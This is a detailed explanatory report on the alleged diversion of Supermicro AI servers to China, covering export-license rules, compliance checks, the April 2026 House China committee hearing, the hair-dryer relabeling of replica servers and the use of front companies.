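# How smugglers allegedly hid AI servers bound for China: the methods described at the April 2026 House China committee hearing

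## AI servers, export licenses and the checks on where the machines go

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government export license before selling the most capable AI chips to China. Some of the chips have reached China anyway through diversion, which means sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing these chips through a company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, puts the Southeast Asian company's purchases at about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025.

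### The machines

An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips, usually eight or more, along with processors, memory and networking. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video graphics but also suit AI because both involve doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Nvidia makes most of them. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers, the indictment refers to three Nvidia products: the H100, the H200 (the same processor with more and faster memory) and the newer, much faster B200.

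A server with eight H100s or H200s weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as eight average American homes. It typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and B200 machines cost more. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 each, that would be about 1,700 machines.

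Smuggling cases involve whole servers more often than loose chips, mainly because most customers buy the chips already installed in servers. The B200 and the fastest versions of the H100 and H200 come as modules, which are mounted eight to a board and connected by high-speed links. A single module is of little use without the board, power supply and cooling. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy the boards and sell finished servers that a buyer can put in a rack and switch on.

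Some cases involve loose chips, since Nvidia also sells some models as plug-in cards. In a separate case, the Justice Department alleged that a group exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement then stopped two more shipments, which involved 50 separate H200s and ten complete Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines containing H100s.

### Which sales needed a license

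The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and extended the controls. It took effect on 17 November 2023 and governed most of the events described below.

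Under the revised rule, a chip's status depends mainly on its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H200 scores the same, and the B200 scores about 36,000. All three are far above the main control threshold of 4,800. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists servers with controlled chips alongside the chips themselves, so putting a chip in a server does not remove it from the controls.

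The license requirement came close to a ban for China, because BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The same policy covered Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

Whether a buyer in Southeast Asia needed a license depended partly on the country. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the 2023 rule extended the license requirement to destinations that the United States lists for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5), except those that also belong to certain groups of closer partners. BIS said it was concerned that chips sold to these places would move on to China. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official BIS list, included Burma, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam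 in Group D as of November 2024, but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

The other was the buyer's ownership. From 17 November 2023, any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there, needed a license wherever it took delivery. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed one even when a Singaporean firm did not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* says exporters have to check who owns the recipient as well as where it is located.

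In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for these chips almost everywhere. Enforcement was due to begin on 15 May, but on 13 May BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. The text remained in the regulations, and some exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that the agency had suspended only the new worldwide requirement, and that the one for Chinese-owned buyers had applied continuously since November 2023.

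In 2024 and 2025, BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand that had no Chinese parent, so sellers shipped to them without licenses. A November 2026 rule has since changed this. Chris McGuire's December 2026 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a license because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper.

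US law also restricts re-exports, which are shipments of US-controlled items from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian company could lawfully receive a rack of H100 servers without a license but could not lawfully send one of them to Shenzhen. The export regulations also prohibit anyone, including the seller, from going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and BIS warns companies against deliberately avoiding such knowledge.

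The policy for China has loosened somewhat since then. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a license, but BIS now decides case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and weaker chips fall within these limits, but the B200 does not. The applicant must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods before they leave. Only direct exports from the United States qualify. The presumption of denial remains for re-exports and for Chinese-owned buyers in third countries.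 The purchases in the Supermicro case date from 2024 and 2025, before the new policy.

### The checks, in the order a server meets them

When a sale needs a license, government officials examine it before the goods move. A sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent did not go through that review, but it was still subject to four other checks, two before or during shipment and two after delivery.

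| Check | Who carries it out | When | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the buyer | The seller's compliance team | Before shipment | Who is buying? |
| Customs and freight papers | The exporter and shippers fill them in; customs officers can inspect them | In transit | What is in the box? |
| Audit of the buyer's site | The seller, or an auditor it hires | After delivery | Is it still there? |
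| End-use check | A US official | Usually after delivery, sometimes before | Is it there, and is it the machine that was sold? |

A seller's compliance team checks that its sales obey export law and can hold a shipment until it is satisfied. The company largely decides what the team examines. In *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a December 2024 staff report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS did not require semiconductor companies' compliance programs to contain any specific components.

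BIS guidance from May 2025 suggests that a seller check when a new customer was incorporated, whether it has a Chinese parent company, and whether its line of business fits the order. An incorporation date after October 2022, when the controls began, deserves attention. The seller should also obtain an end-user certification, a signed statement that names the party that will keep and use the goods and describes the intended use. The Justice Department alleges that, in one failed attempt to buy 500 servers, a defendant signed such a certification on behalf of a company in Thailand.

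The guidance also covers the data center, because AI servers need so much electricity and cooling. The seller should ask the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. Data centers above 10 megawatts call for extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts can power roughly a thousand servers at about 10 kilowatts each, not counting cooling.

Once the compliance team releases an order, the exporter files a declaration in the Automated Export System, the US government's database of outgoing shipments, and issues a commercial invoice. Both carry a classification number that identifies the kind of item under export law. Many AI servers fall under 5A992.z, but the database records only 5A992, which also covers a lot of ordinary computer equipment. The 2023 rule therefore requires exporters to put the full classification at the start of the goods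 description and on the invoice, partly so that companies abroad can recognize a controlled item. The US filing covers only the trip out of the United States. If someone later moves the server from one foreign country to another, the shipper and the customs authorities along the way handle the papers for that trip.

BIS calls it a best practice for suppliers to visit the data center after delivery or send independent certified auditors, but its guidance does not require this. An auditor can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records. The serial number is printed on a sticker on the machine or its box and ties the machine to the maker's sales records. The server's electronics also store identifying data, which a technician can read when the machine is on.

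The last check is the government's end-use check, in which a US official visits to confirm who has, or will have, an exported item and how they use it. A visit after delivery, called a post-shipment verification, is meant to confirm that the goods are where the exporter declared them to be. The Senate subcommittee called these checks a critical enforcement tool but found that BIS could not afford enough of them. Most buyers are unlikely to get a visit for every order. During a visit, the official can compare the sale's paperwork with the equipment on site.

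### An ordinary lawful sale

Suppose that in June 2025 a cloud company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 32 servers with eight H200 chips each from an American maker for about $10 million. The cloud company was founded in 2019, has Malaysian owners and rents computing power to local banks and hospitals.

The maker's compliance team first checks who owns the buyer and finds no Chinese parent, so the sale needs no license. But the buyer had never bought chips of this class before October 2022, which is on BIS's list of warning signs. The same is true of many honest buyers because the AI boom is so new, and the team asks for an explanation. The buyer produces contracts with two hospitals that want to run AI models on medical images, and signs a certification naming itself as the end user. The data center in Johor confirms in writing that the buyer is a tenant and that the site can supply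 cooling and the roughly 320 kilowatts the servers will draw. The team then releases the order.

The maker packs the servers in its own boxes, with a serial-number label on each box and on the machine inside. Its export declaration names the Malaysian company as the recipient and begins the goods description with 5A992.z, the same classification as on the invoice. The freight company's papers list the goods as servers, and a customs officer who opened a box in Los Angeles or Johor would find a server.

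In October an auditor hired by the maker visits the data center. The 32 servers are running in their racks, and their serial numbers match the sales department's list. The following spring a US official arrives for a post-shipment verification with the export declaration and the same list. The company's manager takes the official to the racks, where the machines that left the factory are processing scans for the two hospitals.

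## What was said at the hearing, and how firm the evidence is

On Thursday 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. Its chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, described the relabeled servers in his opening remarks. The details came from an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan had unsealed four weeks earlier, and Moolenaar got one of them wrong. No jury has heard the case yet, though one of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty.

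### The hearing

In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar (2026) called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement" and used the Supermicro case as his main example. He said the case "would be" the largest export control violation in US history. He said that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and an alleged conspirator had used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels, which they then put on fake server boxes. He added that the smugglers had created fake AI servers so that US enforcement officers would think the chips were still in Southeast Asia. Most of the statement was about chipmaking equipment, Chinese companies' use of American chips through foreign cloud services, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

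André Carson of Indiana, who gave the Democrats' opening statement, mentioned the indictment in one sentence, saying that the Justice Department had charged people with trying to smuggle restricted chips to China (*Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*). He agreed with Moolenaar about enforcement and wanted the Commerce Department to pursue violators as forcefully as it could. He objected to the administration's immigration limits and research cuts, which he thought would do more to end the United States' lead.

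Of the three witnesses, Dmitri Alperovitch covered smuggling in the most detail. He chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, and is a former chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, called the Supermicro indictment the highest-profile case to date and listed it alongside two other chip cases from late 2025. He wrote that in many of these cases the goods passed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Analysts and the Commerce Department had already flagged that route, and he blamed weak enforcement for its continued use. He proposed that chips report their approximate location. He did not discuss labels or dummy servers, and his cited source for the Supermicro case was the Justice Department's press release.

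Yusuf Mahmood directs AI and emerging technology policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. His written testimony described how Chinese companies and the Communist Party "steal and subvert American AI". Rosen (2026), who attended the hearing, reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that Mahmood described distillation, trade secret theft and the poisoning of American models through hacking. The third witness, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, said that export controls were not a complete solution but had given the United States some time.

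Ro Khanna of California, the committee's ranking Democrat, asked mostly about AI models. According to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), he asked whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced models illicitly. Chan called it a major issue but said access to computing power was "up there" too. Alperovitch said leading AI researchers had consistently told him that China's fast progress was due to distillation and American chips. Khanna then argued that national security required AI regulation and a strong agency to carry it out. Mahmood suggested $50 million to $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's center for AI standards.

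Other Democrats asked about Anthropic's Mythos model, manufacturing jobs and chip packaging. The Democrats' account contains no question about how smugglers hide servers. The House Select Committee on China's page for the hearing, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), links to video of the full session but has no transcript.

### The committee's report of the same day

The House Select Committee on China released a report that morning, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). One of its eight findings is about chip and server smuggling. The committee wrote that smugglers try to conceal the real end user, send the goods through a permissive country and get them to China before anyone in the compliance system notices. It cited six criminal cases as support.

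| Date in the report | Case | Concealment, as the committee describes it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Dell and Supermicro servers in Singapore | A shell company, Luxuriate Your Life, posed as the end user |
| August 2025 | ALX Solutions, charged in Los Angeles | A front company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor, Tampa | A real estate front company sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand |
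| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper | Warehouse workers put a fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN", on chips and declared them as "adapters" |
| March 2026 | Supermicro | Dummy servers and fabricated documents deceived compliance auditors |
| March 2026 | Attempted order of 750 servers worth $170 million | Thai front companies posed as buyers |

Front companies appear in four of the six descriptions, while relabeling and dummy servers each appear in one. Prosecutors say a company also posed as the buyer in the Supermicro case, which would make five. When the report came out, the committee could cite a guilty plea in only one case, Operation Gatekeeper. The other cases rested on charges.

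The report also covers a form of concealment that would come after the chips arrive. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. According to the House Select Committee on China, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had such chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected the company to "remove the technical indicators" that might show which chips it had used. That is an anonymous official's prediction, and it concerns traces of the chips rather than stickers on machines.

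The committee said that it used "steal" in the report's title in a broad strategic sense, which covers both plainly unlawful conduct and conduct that existing law may not reach. The smuggling cases are plainly unlawful conduct if prosecutors prove them. To make smuggling harder, the committee asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, and the STOP Shells Act, which would extend export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

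Neither the report's entry on Supermicro nor Alperovitch's testimony adds independent evidence about what happened in the warehouse. The hair dryer, the detail the case became known for, does not appear in the report's smuggling finding.

### Who held the hair dryer

Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal in the Southern District of New York on 17 March 2026 (case 1:26-cr-00100), and the court unsealed it two days later. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears only the prosecution's side. The grand jury has to find probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict. The Justice Department noted in its press release that readers should treat every fact in it as an allegation.

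According to prosecutors, the two people with the hair dryer were Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer", and an unnamed broker, "Broker-1". Commerce Department officials were due to inspect the servers Supermicro had sold to the Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1. Sun and Broker-1 allegedly went to a warehouse Company-1 rented and unboxed replica servers. They used the hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then repacked the replicas in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department published stills with both men circled. The inspection took place in December 2025.

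Moolenaar was right that the case involved serial-number labels and fake servers, and that US officials were a target. But he described Liaw as being in the warehouse, and the indictment gives Liaw a different role. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarizes that role. Prosecutors say Liaw and his colleague Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang directed Company-1 to place its orders. As those orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team held shipments and began audits, and the two men allegedly worked to get the holds removed.

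The error matters because Liaw denies the charges, and video of him relabeling a fake server would be strong evidence against him. The published stills show two other people. Prosecutors do not need such a video to convict him of conspiracy, but they will have to prove in some other way that he knowingly joined the plan. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, repeated Moolenaar's version as fact, almost word for word, in its account of the hearing.

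Press reports changed other details. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing* that the alleged smugglers had removed serial numbers from equipment and created "fake server shipments" to disguise the movement of chips. In the prosecutors' account, the serial-number stickers went onto replicas that stood in a warehouse after the real servers had left for China, which made the missing servers appear to be present. The IANS wording could instead suggest that the alleged smugglers stripped the numbers from real machines to make them harder to trace, or sent decoy cargo to a port.

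IANS also called Liaw "Wally Liu" and quoted Moolenaar as saying the case was the largest export control violation in US history. Moolenaar's prepared text and Rosen's account from the hearing room both have "would be".

In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that prosecutors had alleged Liaw was the "mastermind", a word that does not appear in the Justice Department's press release. Fortune also described the stickers as shipping labels meant to fool auditors. Prosecutors link the hair dryer to the government's inspection. They say some of the same replicas were already in a Company-1 warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. Press reports often treated the audit and the inspection as one event.

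The source of the stickers is less clear. Moolenaar's wording suggests that they were originals from genuine servers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reported that, according to the indictment, the two men took labels off both genuine server boxes and dummies. The Justice Department's press release says only that they removed and attached labels and stickers. Original stickers would carry numbers that matched Supermicro's sales records.

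### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

The larger figure covers everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say Company-1 made these purchases at the defendants' direction and that many of the machines were assembled in the United States. They do not say in the press release that all the machines went to China.

The $510 million covers only American-assembled servers that prosecutors say went to China during a few weeks of spring 2025. By their account, the diverted servers were worth between $510 million and $2.5 billion in all. Prosecutors have not published a total, but they say "massive quantities" reached China over the course of the scheme, which suggests a figure well above $510 million.

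Extending the rate from those few weeks would not give a reliable total either. Company-1 bought about $510 million of servers in about three weeks, or $170 million a week, roughly seven times its average weekly spending over the two years. The period ended around 15 May 2025, when enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule and its wider license requirement was due to begin. That deadline may explain the rush, although the Justice Department's press release does not mention it.

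Many accounts treat the two figures as one. Kara Scannell of CNN reported that the three men were charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the committee's report has the same wording. Early in his testimony, Alperovitch described about $2.5 billion in diverted servers, but a few pages later he gave the same amount as the operation's sales since 2024, which is closer to the allegation.

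Moolenaar's comparison with earlier cases depends on the same distinction. He called the matter a "$2.5 billion chip smuggling case" and did not say how he had measured other violations.

### Where the case stands for each defendant

The indictment charged all three men with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the men deceived the company.

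Federal agents arrested Sun, a 44-year-old citizen of Taiwan, in California on 19 March. He first pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. On 8 October 2026 he changed his plea to guilty in federal court in Manhattan. The change became public the next day through newly unsealed court documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*.

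Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. The first three counts match the March indictment. The obstruction count is new, and the reports of the plea do not identify the conduct behind it.

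By pleading guilty to these counts, Sun admitted that he had agreed with at least one other person to commit each crime. His plea does not automatically confirm every act in the indictment. Reuters attributed two of the most specific claims, that Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 and that he made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, to the indictment rather than to anything he said in court. Sun has therefore not publicly admitted anything about the hair dryer. Even so, the warehouse story is better supported than it was in April, because one of the two men prosecutors identify in the footage has now admitted being part of a conspiracy to defraud the government.

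*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* added that the details of any cooperation arrangement remain undisclosed. Courts often sentence a cooperating defendant only after he has had a chance to testify against others. The September date, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start, is consistent with cooperation but does not establish it.

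Agents arrested Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen, on the same day as Sun. He resigned from all his positions at Supermicro the next day. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $5 million bond. His trial was originally set for 2 November 2026.

The judge has since moved the trial to March 2027. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported on 10 June that the delay followed a statement to the court by Liaw's lawyer that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could include documents that would help the defense. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the subpoena sought information about Liaw and the others in the indictment. It also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, had separately requested documents about Supermicro's customers,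 including Company-1.

A jury in Liaw's case cannot treat Sun's guilty plea as proof of Liaw's guilt, but it could hear Sun testify and decide whether to believe him.

**Chang.** Prosecutors describe Chang, 53, as a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him a sales manager. He was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. As of October 2026, he had not appeared in court, so he had not entered a plea.

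Supermicro also conducted its own investigation. In August it said it had taken action against employees in sales, technical support and business development, and had dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It also said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The policy violations do not by themselves show that those employees joined a conspiracy, and prosecutors have not charged anyone else at the company in this case.

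### Alleged, admitted and unknown

| Subject | Alleged | Admitted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China | At least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of 2025 | Sun: conspiring to violate export controls and to smuggle goods | The total value that reached China |
| Labels and hair dryer | Sun and Broker-1 relabeled replicas before a US inspection | No public admission of this act | Who Broker-1 is, and whether the stickers came from genuine servers |
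| Deceiving the government | Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer | Sun: conspiring to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice | What conduct the obstruction count covers |
| Liaw's role | He directed orders and worked to remove compliance holds | Nothing; he denies the charges | Whether Sun will testify against him |
| Chang's role | He directed orders and helped manage audits | Nothing; he has not appeared in court | Whether he will face trial |

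## Front companies posing as the buyer

A server maker relies mostly on the buyer to say who is buying its machines. A front company exploits this by posing as the end user to hide the real buyer. The other deceptions in the Supermicro case depended on this one. The replicas that filled Company-1's warehouses, for example, were needed only because the company had claimed to be keeping the servers.

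Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracy, but no court has yet tested what prosecutors say about Liaw, Chang and Company-1.

### The orders and the route

Prosecutors say the orders began with brokers whose customers in China wanted servers. Liaw and Chang, two Supermicro managers who worked closely with the brokers, allegedly told executives at Company-1 to place purchase orders with Supermicro as though the servers were for Company-1 itself. According to the Justice Department, the group used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go.

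Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China.

On paper, only that last trip needed an export license, provided that Company-1 had no Chinese parent and its country was not on BIS's restricted lists. But the requirement depends on the real destination, so a server that its sellers already meant for China needed a license when it left the United States. Prosecutors say that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had one.

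Accounts differ slightly on when this began. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) gives October 2023, while a Reuters report carried by KSEV Radio gives "around 2024". The earlier date is probably when the alleged conspiracy started and the later one when the sales started, since the $2.5 billion in purchases were made in 2024 and 2025.

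Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

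Trade records partly support the identification of OBON as Company-1. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1. They rose steeply in April and May 2025, around the time of the $510 million in alleged diversions. Thai import records cannot show whether the servers later left Thailand or whether the claim about Alibaba is true.

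If Bloomberg's sources are right, Company-1 had some real business. In May 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok. A person familiar with Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped create, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of its server suppliers. Siam AI says it has no involvement in the alleged smuggling. A company with some real business makes a more convincing front than a real estate firm like the one in the Tampa case, because it could truthfully answer many of a seller's questions.

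### False records and leases

Supermicro had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1 executives prepared false documents and sent false messages to get that approval. Because there was no license application for officials to review, the documents only had to satisfy Supermicro's compliance team.

Some of the documents named Company-1 as the end user. Others concerned where the servers would run. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Chang helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center capacity for all the servers it was buying.

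A buyer that really meant to run these servers would have had to rent a lot of space with a very large power supply. A compliance reviewer could reasonably ask where that space was, which would give a front company a reason to fake a lease. $2.5 billion buys around 8,300 servers at about $300,000 each. At 10 kilowatts per server, they would draw about 83 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than eight times the level at which BIS advises sellers to examine a data center more closely. The servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would alone have needed about 17 megawatts.

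A lease supplied by the buyer is weak evidence that the data center exists. BIS recommends that sellers get written confirmation from the data center itself, and a false lease is much less useful against a seller that does so.

A seller allegedly asked similar questions in the alleged scheme to buy servers through Thai companies, which prosecutors charged separately in March 2026. In a June 2023 group chat quoted by the Justice Department, one defendant wrote that the seller needed more details "about your company, customers, revenue, etc." Another replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Those men allegedly had to fool the seller from outside, but in the Supermicro case, two of the people accused of arranging false papers worked for the seller, so they were well placed to know what its compliance team wanted to see.

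### How the holds came off

According to Bloomberg's timeline, which is based on the indictment, the compliance team audited Company-1 and temporarily paused shipments in October 2024, after a rapid increase in sales. It paused them again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold. In August 2025 it ordered another review, for which Sun allegedly staged dummy servers.

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed and to weaken the reviews. Besides helping with the leases, Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The $510 million in alleged diversions began in late April, the same month as one of the holds, so Supermicro resumed shipping to Company-1 shortly before, or during, the largest burst of smuggling that prosecutors have described.

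Several days after the August audit, BIS asked Supermicro to stop all shipments to Company-1. Liaw and Chang could not get this hold lifted by persuading colleagues, and it was still in effect when the grand jury issued the indictment in March 2026.

In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had fooled federal authorities and its compliance team. In *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, Gerut (2026) reports a harsher view from David Rybicki, a white-collar defense lawyer at K&L Gates, who said that there had obviously been serious compliance failures and that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme.

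Rybicki's criticism is fair about the outcome, but the team had stopped shipments at least twice. It saw that something about the customer needed explaining, then accepted explanations that prosecutors say were false. Such explanations are hard to check if the team's information about a customer comes through the company's sales side. Liaw ran business development and sat on the board, so he would have been difficult to overrule even if a reviewer had doubts.

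Supermicro had also reviewed some of its exports in 2024, after its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned. Susie Giordano, a board member, led the review, which covered 11 transactions the auditor had flagged. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew that its products might be diverted. She checked whether the shipments had complied with the law when they left. A sale to a front company can easily pass that test, because the paperwork shows a buyer that needs no license.

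### The incentive to sell

Company-1 quickly became a major Supermicro customer. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that it ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. Bloomberg attributes nearly the same amount to the quarter ending in June 2024 alone. Both figures can be right, because Supermicro's fiscal year ends in June and almost all of the year's sales to Company-1 could have come in the last quarter.

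Either way, about $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion in purchases must have come after June 2024. The Wire China (2026) calculated that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from this one buyer. Liaw also had a personal interest in the company's revenue, since he and his wife owned 2.6% of its shares.

Gerut quotes messages from the indictment in which Liaw pressed to ship quickly. After the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Enforcement was due to start on 15 May, two days after the date he gave. A few days after that text, he wrote, "We can ship all your 512 x B200 by Feb", and again urged speed. If 512 was the number of chips, they would have filled 64 servers.

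That deadline was a serious threat to a front company because, once sales to Southeast Asia needed a license, the government would have examined Company-1 before the servers left.

The messages do not show on their own that Liaw knew the servers were going to China. Many honest sellers rush to deliver before a new restriction takes effect, and a real data-center company in Thailand would have wanted its B200s before the deadline as much as a smuggler would. A defense lawyer could argue that Liaw was just impatient to supply a good customer.

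Two later exchanges are harder to explain that way. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more chip smuggling arrests, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis. An innocent customer might also worry about such news, and emojis are open to interpretation. The strongest evidence would be the messages that, according to prosecutors, discussed where in China the servers would go. If those messages include Liaw and are as clear as prosecutors suggest, the argument about an impatient salesman becomes much weaker.

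### Resellers, front companies and cloud companies

Many companies buy AI servers to resell them, which is a normal part of the computer trade. A reseller becomes a front company when it hides its customer and claims to be the end user. The same firm can do both. OBON, for instance, could have supplied servers openly to one customer and posed as the end user for another.

A cloud company keeps the servers in its own data center and rents out their computing power over the internet. Its clients may include the same Chinese companies that US controls prevent from buying the chips. As Bloomberg notes, US law has generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips located overseas, and Alibaba is among those known to do so. BIS issued a rule on remote access in 2026, but for most of the period when Company-1 was buying, the main legal question was where the servers were and who owned the company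 that held them.

| Kind of buyer | Where the servers end up | Who uses them | Position under US law in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | With a customer it names | That customer | Lawful if the customer could lawfully receive them |
| Front company for a buyer in China | In China | The hidden buyer | Unlawful without a license |
| Cloud company with Chinese clients | In its own data center outside China | The clients, over the internet | Generally lawful if the company had no Chinese parent |

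A middleman does not protect a seller that knows where the goods are going. Between 2001 and 2003, Supermicro exported servers and other equipment to Iran six times through a distributor in Dubai. BIS said that a senior sales director knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid a $150,000 criminal fine, plus separate civil penalties. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw in that case.

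Front companies are harder to spot because renting is legal. Chinese customers would be a warning sign at a company that resells servers, but they are ordinary for a cloud company in Malaysia. A buyer can truthfully tell the seller that it serves Chinese clients, and the seller still has to find out whether the buyer keeps the servers in Johor or ships them to China.

### Megaspeed of Singapore

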